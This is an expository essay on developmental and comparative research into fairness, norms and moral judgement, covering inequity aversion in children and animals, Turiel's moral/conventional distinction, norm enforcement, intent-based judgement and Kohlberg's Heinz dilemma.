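Nina might refuse one sweet because Leo would get four, or because one sweet looks disappointing beside four. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) tested this by having 201 children aged four to nine play opposite an empty seat, where the sweets on the far tray would go back into the bag. Children of all ages still refused one against four more often than one against one, so part of their objection did not depend on another child getting more. They refused more often in a companion experiment with a partner, so the partner also mattered. Eight- and nine-year-olds refused the larger share only when another child was there to get the smaller one.

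The companion experiment also tested whether children refuse in order to get a better offer from the adult. The adult chose half of the offers, and a shuffled pack of cards determined the other half. Children refused both kinds equally often, although refusing could not influence the cards.

However, a child who refuses the smaller share because of her partner may just be trying to stop the other child getting ahead, rather than thinking about fairness. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that four-year-olds refuse it out of spite. The formula cannot separate the two motives, since $\alpha$ covers both envy and a sense of injustice.

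### Knowing the norm and following it

Young children often say that people should share equally but then keep more for themselves. Smith, Blake and Harris studied this gap in a 2013 paper, *I should but I won't*. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* estimated the weights in a model of this kind from decisions that children and adults made for themselves or for others. When their own share was at stake, children were less averse than adults to having more. When they decided for others, they were more averse to it than adults were. Their aversion to having less did not reliably differ from adults' in either case. Children evidently know the standard long before they apply it to shares that favour them. So Nina could agree with her cousin about what the grandfather should have done and still keep four sweets if he gave them to her.

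### Seven societies

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) used the game with the two handles to test 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Children in all seven places came to refuse the smaller share. This began earliest in the United States and Canada, at 4 to 6, and latest in a Maya village in Mexico, at about 10. Children refused the larger share only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they began several years later than they began refusing the smaller one.

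Blake and colleagues suggest that refusing the larger share depends more on culture than refusing the smaller one does. Western parents may encourage children to worry earlier about their standing with their peers, or children may pick up norms of equality where adults often trade with strangers. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why those children resembled the North Americans. These explanations remain guesses, because the study covered only seven places, which differ in many ways. To test the explanation about schools, researchers could try the game in Ugandan communities with similar norms but different schools.

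The children in the other four places may still have cared about fairness. Refusing four sweets against one takes away the other child's only sweet, so a generous girl in Peru might accept all four and share them afterwards. Blake and colleagues cite studies in which children in some non-Western societies divided things more equally than Western children did. They also cite work by House and colleagues as evidence that generosity generally increases with age across societies, and suggest that older children behave more fairly because they have come to treat their society's norms as their own. On this view, local norms begin to influence how children respond to an advantage in middle childhood, around eight in the Western samples and perhaps later elsewhere. Children who still accept the larger share at 12 may refuse it as adults.

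Children in all seven places refuse the smaller share, which suggests that they need little local instruction to do so. This is weaker evidence that the objection is unlearned, since children everywhere compete for things and experience losing. The study also included no foraging or herding societies.

### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment on five female capuchin monkeys. Two monkeys sat in neighbouring cages, and each could trade a token to an experimenter for food. They usually traded if both got cucumber. If the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other monkey more often kept the token or rejected the cucumber. Some monkeys threw the cucumber at the experimenter, and a video of this became famous. The monkeys were least willing to trade when the neighbour got a grape without handing over a token.

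The monkeys seemed to mind unequal rewards, but refusing the cucumber did not reduce the inequality, because the neighbour kept her grape. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, let a grape be worth $g$ to the monkey and a piece of cucumber $c$, and let $\alpha$ be how strongly she dislikes having less than her neighbour. Accepting the cucumber is worth $c - \alpha(g - c)$ to her. Refusing it is worth $-\alpha g$, which is lower by $c(1 + \alpha)$. The formula therefore predicts that a monkey that dislikes having less will always take the cucumber. She could still refuse in protest. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, point out that people often reject unfair offers even when the other person loses nothing.

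A second problem is that the monkeys also often refused the poorer reward when Brosnan and de Waal put the grape in an empty cage. Like the children who played without a partner, they may have liked a poor reward less when a better one was nearby.

### The reanalysis of 23 studies

Over the next two decades, researchers ran similar experiments on many species, with mixed results. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 23 of these studies, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including apes, monkeys, parrots and crows. In every study an animal could accept or refuse what it was offered while a partner got the same or a better deal.

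To separate inequity from disappointment, Ritov's group classified each experimental condition by whether a partner got a better deal (better food, or the same food for less work) and whether a better food was shown, even if nobody got it. The experimenter might, for example, pick up the better food. A monkey could be disappointed to see a grape in an empty cage, even though no other monkey had received it. Ritov's group made three comparisons, allowing the effects to differ between species, studies and individual animals. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios for refusal, where 1 means no difference.

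| Comparison | Change in the odds of refusal | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal, against all other conditions | 1.29 times | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.67 times | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner gets a better deal, against better food merely on show | 1.00 times | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The third comparison matters most because it tests whether animals minded what their partner got. If they did, they should have refused more when a partner ate the grape than when nobody did, and on average they did not. Animals did refuse more when a better food was visible, as the disappointment hypothesis predicts, although that analysis was exploratory.

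An animal may be disappointed in the food or in the person handing it out. Ritov favours the second explanation, saying in a University of California, Berkeley press release (republished by Neuroscience News as *Do Animals Really Understand Fairness?*) that the animals seem to protest at "the human not treating them as well as they could". In a 2017 experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees refused the worse food more often when a person gave it to them than when a machine did, whether or not a partner was present. But only two of the 23 studies used both people and machines, so the pooled data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

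Oberliessen and Kalenscher object that to be disappointed in a person, an animal must realise that the person could have done better, which is a sophisticated thought. They add that such an animal might still feel unfairly treated. It might, but resenting a stingy experimenter regardless of what a neighbour gets is not inequity aversion, which requires comparing shares.

### How much the reanalysis leaves open

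Finding no evidence of an effect does not show that there is none. Ritov said in the same press release that any effect must be very weak and might show up only in specific settings. That is reasonable for the average across species, but the third comparison included only 30 capuchins, and its interval runs from 0.86 to 2.29, so a neighbour's grape could more than double a capuchin's odds of refusing. Ritov's group could not get data from seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion, so including them would probably not have changed the overall result.

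Ritov's group also left out most research on dogs, which counts how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up and so does not fit an analysis of single refusals. They excluded choice experiments, in which an animal picks between an equal and an unequal division and can therefore change what its partner gets. Oberliessen and Kalenscher report evidence of inequity aversion from such an experiment with rats, but not from one with dogs. Ritov's group also excluded tasks in which two animals work together for food, although fairness may matter most in these.

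This difference in what a refusal does also makes it hard to compare animals with children. Ritov and colleagues cite McAuliffe's experiment as evidence that a partner matters to humans in an equivalent task. But a child who refused could stop her partner from getting four sweets, while most of the animals could not stop their partner from getting a grape. Children may refuse more with a partner partly because refusing then changes what the partner gets. To make the comparison fair, researchers could let the partner keep the four sweets whatever the child decides.

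No direct reply from defenders of animal inequity aversion has settled these questions, but a later experiment found evidence of it in bonobos. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) repeated an older token experiment and combined the old and new data, which covered nine bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would trade were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got better food. The older study had pooled bonobos with chimpanzees and orangutans and found no such effect, so averaging across species can hide an effect in one of them.

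In a second experiment, Radovanović's group varied whether a person or a machine gave out the food and whether a partner was present. Bonobos refused food from the machine more often when a partner was there to get the better food, which fits inequity aversion but not disappointment in a person. They did not do this when a person gave out the food, even though a person had also done so in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Only three bonobos used the machine, which is too few to reject the reanalysis, so more need to be tested.

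Even a clear positive result would concern only the animal's own share. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups* (2025), Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann proposed that human fairness grew out of expectations about how particular partners should behave. A chimpanzee could have such expectations of its keeper without caring how the keeper divides food between two other chimpanzees. Experiments in which an animal can only accept or refuse its own food cannot show whether it would, like Nina's cousin, think such a division wrong.

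## Recognising and enforcing norms

The cousin who thought the grandfather's division wrong had no sweets at stake, so she was applying a norm rather than protecting her own share. Children start correcting people who break norms at two or three. By about four, they treat a rule against hitting differently from a rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Chimpanzees attack those who steal from them, but researchers disagree about whether any nonhuman animal has norms.

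### What makes something a norm

Suppose all the children at a nursery hang their coats on pegs. This may be a mere regularity, if the floor is wet and each child has her own reason to keep her coat off it. It may be a habit the children brought from home, or they may copy each other without thinking. They may simply prefer a tidy cloakroom. Or a big boy may have threatened to kick any coat he finds on the floor.

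Each explanation leads us to expect a different reaction when Tom drops his coat. If hanging up coats is only a habit or a regularity, nobody has to mind. A girl who likes tidiness may complain, but only as she might complain about his singing. The big boy's threat gives Tom a reason to use the peg only when the boy is around. If there is a norm, the other children think Tom has done something wrong even though his coat is not in their way, and they would think the same of anyone else who did it. Jensen and colleagues call these two features binding force and generality.

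A chimpanzee that attacks a thief may be enforcing a norm against theft, but anger at losing food explains the attack just as well. A three-year-old watching a game she has no part in, by contrast, has lost nothing when she tells a puppet that breaks the rules, "You can't do that." The puppet has just done it, so she presumably means that it mustn't. Still, she may be repeating a phrase she hears from adults, or may have liked the game better as it was.

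### Pushing and pyjamas

The psychologist Elliot Turiel studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that children up to about six call an act wrong because people get punished for it. Turiel doubted this. From the 1970s he and his colleagues described familiar misdeeds to children and asked a standard set of questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* sets out. The typical answers look like this:

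| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | It isn't what people do here, or the teacher will be cross |

Turiel called the answers about pushing moral and those about pyjamas conventional. Children usually gave moral answers about hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things, and conventional answers about chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name. Most children answered this way by their fourth birthday, and many did earlier. In 1981 Judith Smetana found that preschool children also considered moral breaches more serious than conventional ones and more deserving of punishment, and were more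 likely to say that moral breaches would be wrong even without a rule.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Kohlberg's view. If children took "wrong" to mean only "punished", they should judge pushing acceptable when a teacher permits it. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many countries and in children with autism, though the evidence on psychopaths is mixed.

It is less clear that the questions pick out *moral* judgements. Turiel borrowed his criteria from philosophers, who had never agreed on them. The best defence of the criteria is that people's answers to the questions correlate. If people who think an act wrong despite permission also think it wrong everywhere, and explain this by the harm or injustice it does, the questions probably pick out a real category in human psychology. This defence depends on whether the answers still correlate when the examples change.

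### How children might build the distinction

Turiel thought children work the distinction out for themselves. A girl who sees one child hit another can see that it hurts, and she concludes that hitting is wrong without anyone telling her. But she has to learn from other people that a boy in pyjamas has broken a rule, so she can accept that other people might change it. Blair's theory of harm aversion also starts from the victim's distress, but it relies on conditioning rather than inference.

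Seeing the consequences cannot be quite enough, though. A boy who wins every race may make his little brother cry, but few children think he should lose. To understand why hitting is wrong and winning is not, a child needs some idea of which hurts people are entitled to cause. Turiel included justice and rights along with harm, but rights are harder to observe than distress. Jensen and colleagues describe an experiment in which three-year-olds defended a character who had the owner's permission to use an object when another character tried to take it away. The children must have understood something about ownership, which they are unlikely to have learned only by watching people get upset.

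Children also give moral answers about acts that seem to harm nobody. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) mentions a study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave mostly moral answers about mixed bathing and about calling a teacher by his first name. It also cites work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols on disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting into one's own glass at dinner. American children judged these breaches serious and wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities said.

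Turiel's group could reply that people may see a harm that the experimenter does not. They made this reply to Richard Shweder, who had found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, treated it as a moral violation for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. Shweder's participants believed that this would keep the father's soul from salvation, a serious harm if true. The reply works less well for the glass, since the only person who drinks from it is the one who spat in it.

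Nichols proposed instead that children learn all their rules from other people, and treat a rule as moral when it forbids something that already upsets or disgusts them. This explains the glass example better than Turiel's account does. But the college students in Nichols's research, unlike the children, did not think the disgusting acts were wrong everywhere, although they too thought permission made no difference. People may reconsider some of these rules as they get older, which would leave room for the reasoning that Turiel emphasised.

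### Floggings at sea

Kelly and colleagues challenged the other half of Turiel's claim, that harmful acts reliably draw the moral answers. They noticed that experimenters had nearly always asked about playground harms, such as pulling hair, even when the participants were murderers in custody. So they asked 1,635 adults online about more serious acts. Each participant read two versions of a story, said whether the act in each was OK, and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In one pair, a ship's officer gave a drunken sailor five lashes, either 300 years ago, when whipping was common and lawful, or in 2004. In another, the act was keeping slaves, either in ancient Greece and Rome or in the American South. Other pairs varied whether someone in authority had approved the act.

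If people always gave moral answers about harmful acts, neither the date of an act nor approval for it should have affected their answers. Kelly and colleagues report that answers about the graver harms did not follow the pattern found for playground harms, and a later study by Daniel Fessler and colleagues found similar departures.

*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* makes a good objection to the flogging story, which is that the sailor was being punished for his own offence. Someone's authority plausibly affects whether they may inflict corporal punishment, but not whether they may hurt an innocent person. The question may also have misled people, because someone who says that whipping was "OK" for an officer 300 years ago may be excusing him as a man of his time rather than approving of whipping. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza discussed the same results in *The morality of harm*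 (2009), Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied to them in *On the Morality of Harm*, and the dispute remains open.

All the participants were adults, so the study is not evidence that four-year-olds treat pushing someone and wearing pyjamas as the same kind of offence. It does count against a simple version of Turiel's account, in which a child sees that an act hurts someone and concludes that it is wrong everywhere. The objection about the sailor also counts against this version. If it is right, people give the moral answers in response to *unjustified* harm, and a child who watches a victim cry still has to learn what justifies harm.

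### Correcting a puppet

A child who can answer Turiel's questions may not care whether other people follow the rules. To find out, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game in experiments published in 2008. A puppet then asked to join in and made a move that was a mistake in the game. In the control sessions, it made the same move where it broke no rule. Children of both ages protested, criticised or taught the puppet more when the move was a mistake, so they were not simply objecting to the move itself. The three-year-olds were more explicit, and Jensen and colleagues quote the kind of thing they say: "This is how it is done!"

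Children this young need very little evidence to infer a rule. They enforce rules learned from adults more than those learned from other children, and they prefer a reliable teacher to an unreliable one, but they don't have to be taught deliberately. In one experiment by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds happened to see an adult confidently doing something game-like, with no sign that it was for their benefit, and still treated it as the way the thing should be done. Schmidt's group reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who saw a single spontaneous action objected when someone else acted differently, even though the adult had neither said nor done anything to suggest a rule.

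This readiness makes the protests harder to interpret. A child who sees an adult handle an unfamiliar object may think she has learned what the object is for. When the puppet uses it differently, she may say "No, like this!" just as she would to someone holding a spoon by the wrong end. Even in the 2008 game, the puppet had asked to play, so the children may have been helping it do what it was trying to do. If children do see a norm in every confident act, many of the norms they see will not exist, and they must later drop or narrow them, perhaps by noticing how often people act differently.

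Another of Schmidt's experiments makes it less likely that children protest only to help people correct mistakes. Three-year-olds watched members of their own group and outsiders break the rules of a simple game, or destroy someone's property for no obvious reason. They protested about the property whoever destroyed it, but enforced the game rules only on members of their own group. If they were only helping, we would expect them to correct outsiders too, since outsiders had made the same mistakes. The children were not simply ignoring outsiders, because they objected when outsiders destroyed property. They seem to have understood that some rules apply only to people who share them. This is close to the distinction in Turiel's interviews, but here it appeared in the children's behaviour.

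Children can intervene as well as protest. Jensen and colleagues mention a study in which three- and five-year-olds responded to a puppet's theft by putting the stolen object out of everyone's reach or, when they could, returning it to its owner. But a three-year-old who scolds a puppet may say nothing to a bigger child, so the experiments are better evidence that young children recognise breaches than that they enforce norms among other children.

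### Thieves and infants among chimpanzees

Chimpanzees punish theft when they are the victims. In one experiment, they collapsed a table holding food that another chimpanzee had taken from them. In another, dominant chimpanzees watched one chimpanzee take food from another but did not punish the thief, even when they were related to the victim. According to Jensen and colleagues, this was the only experimental test of punishment by uninvolved chimpanzees up to 2014. The result suggests that a chimpanzee that attacks a thief is defending its own food.

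One negative experiment can't show that chimpanzees have no norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) notes that chimpanzees might punish in ways this kind of test does not detect, and that people in some cultures punish on behalf of others much less than people elsewhere. Chimpanzees may also care more about other breaches than about those involving food. Adults tolerate behaviour from infants that they would not accept from juveniles. *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) lists reports of bystanders protesting or intervening when a chimpanzee attacked an infant of their group.

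Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues studied such reactions under controlled conditions by showing captive chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant, along with films of adults fighting, a group hunting a monkey, and other scenes. The chimpanzees looked much longer at the infanticide. Since the comparison films also showed violence, a general interest in violence does not explain the difference. But the infanticide films did not generally make the chimpanzees more agitated. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees may notice a breach of a norm among strangers but react emotionally only when it happens in their own group.

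The chimpanzees may have looked longer at the infanticide because it broke a norm, but people also stare at unusual sights that break no norm, such as an overturned car. In chimpanzees, as in human babies, longer looking shows that they found something unusual or interesting. It doesn't show how the chimpanzees would treat the killer. The reports of intervention are better evidence of norm enforcement, although an animal that steps in may be protecting a relative or responding to the infant's screams.

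### What observation would settle the question

*In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying animal norms without first settling what goes on in the animals' minds. Theorists disagree about what people need to think to follow a norm, so it is hard to say what to look for in a chimpanzee. The framework therefore starts with normative regularities. A normative regularity is a "socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained if individuals conform because of how others react, whether by attacking or avoiding those who deviate or by accepting those who conform. Thirsty animals gathering at the only waterhole do not count, because they are there for the water and not because of how others react.

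Many animal behaviours are candidates for norms. Researchers gave groups of vervet monkeys pink and blue corn, and made one colour taste bad until each group avoided it. Monkeys that later moved to a group with the opposite preference tended to switch colours, although both were now good to eat. In another experiment, a dominant female chimpanzee learned to trade a particular token for carrots. Most of the others in her group kept trading for carrots even after discovering that a different token bought grapes, which they preferred. Andrews and colleagues say that there is usually no record of what happens to an animal that deviates. The monkeys may just have copied what their new group ate.

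Westra and colleagues suggest letting chimpanzees choose between the tokens in private. If they then take the grapes, the presence of the others had kept them choosing carrots. Cecilia Heyes, who thinks that people learn their norm psychology from their culture, describes a similar test in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*. She says vervet monkeys would count as normative in a basic sense if newcomers adopted the local food *because* residents rewarded those who ate it or punished those who did not. Monsó and Moore (2023) explain in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* that Heyes distinguishes such compliance and enforcement from commentary, which is judging in words what is appropriate.

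These tests are well worth running, but they would not distinguish a norm from a threat. Tom hangs up his coat when the big boy is watching, and by this standard a group of nursery children who obeyed only out of fear would have a norm. The marching of Mormon crickets also fits the definition of a normative regularity, because they march in swarms and eat any cricket that stops. Westra's group accept this result because they want a broad category that researchers can divide later. That is a sensible way to organise research, as long as nobody takes a positive finding to mean that the animals think in terms of right and wrong.

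Sceptics ask for evidence of punishment by a third party, since a victim who retaliates may only be defending its own interests. Among cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish, males chase females that bite a client's mucus instead of eating its parasites. The *Animal Normativity* entry calls this arguably the clearest evidence of third-party punishment in animals. But a male that feeds from the same client may also be defending his own interests, since he stands to lose a meal if the client swims off.

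The experiments with children suggest a better test. Researchers could give two groups of vervet monkeys with opposite corn preferences plenty of both colours, and record how residents treat a member of their own group that eats the other group's colour. If the residents have a norm, those who lose nothing by the act should threaten or shun a monkey for eating blue corn in the pink group, and ignore the same act in the blue group. They should react less to equally unusual behaviour that breaks no custom, which would rule out a dislike of novelty as the explanation. The corn should never have tasted bad to the residents tested, because they might otherwise avoid a monkey that smells of bad food. Low-ranking monkeys may notice a breach but be afraid to respond, so it would also help to measure their arousal, as Westra and colleagues recommend for primates generally.

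A result like this would be much closer to the girl's "You can't do that" than anything researchers have found in chimpanzees. One difference would remain, since she can tell the puppet what it did wrong and the puppet can ask her why.

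## Judging by intention and giving reasons

When a child tells a puppet that it has broken a rule, the puppet can answer that it didn't mean to. Adults usually accept this as at least a partial excuse. Young children often don't, and psychologists have argued since the 1930s about why. The reasons children give for their moral judgments also change as they grow up. Lawrence Kohlberg built a theory of moral development on those reasons, though his critics doubt that the reasons do much to produce the judgments.

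### Fifteen cups and one cup

Jean Piaget told children about two boys. John opens a door on his way in to dinner and knocks over a tray he didn't know was behind it, breaking fifteen cups. Henry climbs on a chair to take some jam while his mother is out, and breaks one cup. Piaget asked the children which boy was naughtier. According to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, children of six or seven chose the boy who had done more damage, while older children chose the boy who had the worse intention.

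Piaget thought this change reflected a new idea of what rules are. At first, in what he called heteronomous morality, a child believes that rules come from adults and can't be changed. She recognises wrongdoing by the punishment that follows, and people are punished for breaking cups. Later, in autonomous morality, she comes to see rules as agreements that serve everyone, through dealing with other children as equals. Cooperating with equals requires her to consider their point of view, so she starts to ask what John was trying to do.

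The stories are a poor test of whether children understand accidents, because neither boy meant to break anything. They also set a small difference in motive against a large difference in damage, and the child has to remember both stories. Easier tests produce different results. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, children watched live puppet shows in which one puppet tried to help and another tried to hinder. When intentions and outcomes conflicted, four-year-olds judged by intention. Three-year-olds did so only when the hinderer made three attempts instead of one.

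*Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes some psychologists' view that moral evaluation develops in a U-shape, in which infants and older children take intentions into account, while preschoolers look mainly at outcomes. The evidence about infants comes partly from puppet experiments like Hamlin's, whose best-known result did not replicate. The dip in preschoolers may also come from the tests, since infants only have to look or reach, while preschoolers have to follow a story and answer questions about it.

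### Naughty, or only punishable

In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) separated accidents from failed attempts. At a science museum in Boston, they told two short stories to each of 293 children aged four to eight. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, and Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the bin. After checking that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened, the experimenter asked whether the boy should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy".

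Older children condemned accidents much less than younger children did. Judgments of failed attempts changed less with age, and they didn't change at all when only the first story each child heard was counted. Even four-year-olds mostly condemned a failed attempt to do harm when they heard that story first. Since young children already disapprove of people who mean harm, they seem mainly to learn over these years to excuse those who cause it by accident.

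Children also answered the questions about punishment and naughtiness differently. Counting only each child's first answer, 53 per cent of those asked about punishment would punish the child in the story for an accident, but 34 per cent of those asked about naughtiness called that child naughty. For failed attempts, 56 per cent would punish the child and 77 per cent called the child naughty. Four-year-olds answered the two questions alike, but a difference appeared at five and grew until eight.

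Adults judge in a similar way. Cushman and colleagues describe two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a hot car. The first baby lives because the car's vents happen to stay open, and the second dies because the vents close. People tend to think the two nannies acted equally wrongly but would punish the second much more. Philosophers call this moral luck. If adults still punish partly by outcome, Piaget was wrong to think that judging by intention replaces judging by outcome.

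Cushman's group propose that children acquire a new concept of wrongness based on intention, which then restrains their wish to punish. The effect of question order gives this some support. When children were first asked whether a child who caused an accident was naughty, 30 per cent would punish that child, compared with 52 per cent when they were asked about punishment first. Answering the punishment question first had almost no effect on whether they called the child naughty. If the children had merely wanted to be consistent, their first answer should have influenced their second in either order.

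The wording leaves room for doubt, though, because "naughty" describes the boy, while punishment is something adults do after a breakage. A five-year-old may think Jack is a nice boy but know from experience that boys who break mirrors get into trouble. Or she may blame him for being careless enough to throw a ball near a mirror. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* examines how negligence influences both children's and adults' judgements. A child who condemns an accident because the boy was careless is taking his state of mind into account.

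### The cupcake in the paper bag

Excusing an accident often requires knowing what the person believed. In *The accidental transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) studied this with 162 children aged about three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half. In their story, a boy helping his teacher clear the tables throws away a paper bag, not knowing that it contains another child's cupcake. Children who failed a false-belief test were more likely than those who passed to think he had bad intentions. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed were also more willing to punish him.

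However, Ochoa, Rodini and Moses point out in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* that most of Killen's five-year-olds knew what the boy believed but still rated his intention as neutral. Only the seven-year-olds usually rated it as good. Since the children were not told that he meant well, the younger ones may not have assumed it.

Ochoa and colleagues therefore made the intention explicit. In one of their stories, Bobby wants to make Jacob happy by giving him a kitten, but the kitten and a skunk swap containers while Bobby is away, so he gives Jacob the skunk. In the first study, of 64 children, five-year-olds who understood Bobby's mistake generally judged him by what he had meant to do, but four-year-olds who understood it generally did not. In a simpler second study, of 109 children, four-year-olds also judged by intention, but children of both ages still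 had trouble matching rewards and punishments to intentions. When explaining their rewards and punishments, adults referred to what the character thought or wanted in 88 per cent of their answers, compared with 39 per cent for children, whether or not the children had understood the false belief.

Children may judge by intention at a younger age when they think the offence is real. *Cognitive and affective processes in children’s third-party punishment* (2025) let 123 children aged 5 to 11 in Colombia and Spain punish what they believed was real unfairness or disloyalty. From about age seven, they punished failed attempts more harshly than accidents.

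### A new concept, a better grasp of minds, or more control

These results fit three explanations, which may all be partly right. Children may acquire a new concept of wrongness, as Cushman's group think. Their theory of mind may improve, so they understand more excuses. Or they may get better at holding several facts in mind and resisting the urge to judge by a bad outcome.

Children's better performance on simpler tasks favours the last explanation. A four-year-old who judges Bobby correctly in an easier version of the story already has the relevant concept and knows what Bobby believes. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) likewise found that children can in principle consider false beliefs much as they consider intentions, but that many tasks require too many steps of inference. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* suggests that children of five to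 eight have trouble overriding their first reaction to seeing someone cause suffering.

Cushman's group reply that the questions about naughtiness and punishment make equal demands on theory of mind and control, so neither ability can explain why children excuse accidents at a younger age when asked about naughtiness. But if children strongly associate breakages with punishment, they need more control to resist saying that Jack should be punished than to resist calling him naughty. To test whether the concept comes first, researchers would need to follow the same children for several years, whereas Cushman's group saw each child once.

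Research on autism is informative because many autistic people find it hard to work out what others think. Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, gave a version of Piaget's task to 30 autistic boys, aged nearly 12 on average, and 30 other boys about a year younger. In the story, Margherita plays with scissors while her mother is out and cuts a small hole in her dress. Lucia cuts a big hole in hers while making her mother a present. Only 6 of the autistic boys referred to the girls' intentions when saying who was naughtier, compared with 18 of the others.

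The boys also took a harder false-belief test, about what one character thinks another character believes. Five autistic boys and 15 of the others passed. Among the boys without autism, 11 of the 15 who passed cited intentions, but so did 7 of the 15 who failed. Those seven evidently didn't need such complicated reasoning to see that Lucia meant well. The scoring may also have underrated the autistic boys. Ten of them said that both girls were naughty because they had used scissors unsupervised. Fadda and colleagues counted this answer as immature, although both girls had broken that rule.

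Earlier studies that Fadda's group review make it harder to attribute all the differences between autistic and other people's moral judgements to theory of mind. In one, autistic children were as likely as other children to blame the person with the worse motive, though they mostly explained their answers by retelling the story. In another, autistic adults did as well as other adults on theory-of-mind tests but still judged accidental harm more harshly. These adults may understand innocent intentions when asked about them but rely on that understanding less when making moral judgements, or they may hold people to a stricter standard of care.

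Evidence from adult brains points to both theory of mind and control. The right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, responds when people think about others' beliefs. *Innocent intentions* (Young and Saxe, 2009) found that activity there was related to how readily people forgave accidental harm. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* (Hao and Liu, 2016) summarises the result as more activity going with more lenient judgements. Disrupting the region with magnetic stimulation provides better evidence of a cause than this correlation does. According to Cushman's group, the disruption makes people rely less on mental states when they judge failed attempts, but its effect on judgements of accidents is inconsistent.

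Judging accidents also seems to require mental control. In another study that Cushman's group cite, areas linked to mental conflict and control were more active when adults judged accidental harm than when they judged intentional harm. Failed attempts produced no comparable increase. This fits the finding that children had more trouble excusing an accident than condemning an attempt. But all these brain studies tested adults, and Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, caution that the same brain area usually takes part in many mental processes. Together, the findings suggest that children need some theory of mind to excuse accidents and enough control to use it. The case that they also need a new moral concept depends mostly on the gap between their judgments of naughtiness and their judgments of punishment.

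### A poisoned well in ten societies

Children in Boston learn to excuse accidents among adults who usually excuse them, but adults elsewhere may not. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues, 2016) compares how people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones judged the same stories. In one story, a man puts insecticide in the local water, either knowing it is poisonous or believing it is safe. People in Los Angeles thought a reasonable mistake excused him almost completely. In some of the other societies, people judged him nearly or exactly as harshly as if he had known it was poisonous.

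In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against concluding from this that some societies don't care about intentions. Every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence. The importance of intention also varied as much between kinds of offence as between societies. Barrett and Saxe cite Malagasy villagers who believe that incest ruins crops even if the couple did not know they were related, but who treat someone who kills a neighbour's chicken by accident quite differently from someone who does it on purpose.

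A rule that ignores intention may also have a purpose other than assigning blame. A family that has lost a son needs compensation whether or not the killing was intended, and Western law sometimes holds people liable without fault too. So the societies may differ more in which harms they excuse than in whether they understand intentions. Children therefore have to understand when someone has made a mistake and also learn which mistakes count as excuses where they live. They could not work out the local excuses through a better theory of mind or more self-control.

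### Kohlberg's dilemma

Kohlberg extended Piaget's theory to adolescents and adults, and studied their reasons more than their verdicts. In his best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer and a chemist is selling a drug that might save her for ten times what it costs to make. Her husband Heinz can raise only half the price, and the chemist refuses to sell it for less or let him pay later. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg scored the reasoning, so people could reach the same level with opposite answers, as in these examples:

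| Level | Steal it, because... | Don't steal it, because... |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | He needs his wife and might not get caught | He will go to prison |
| Conventional | A good husband looks after his wife | Society would fall apart if people broke the law whenever it suited them |
| Postconventional | Her right to live outweighs the chemist's right to property, whatever the law says | Fair laws bind everyone who benefits from them, and other patients may have an equal claim to the drug |

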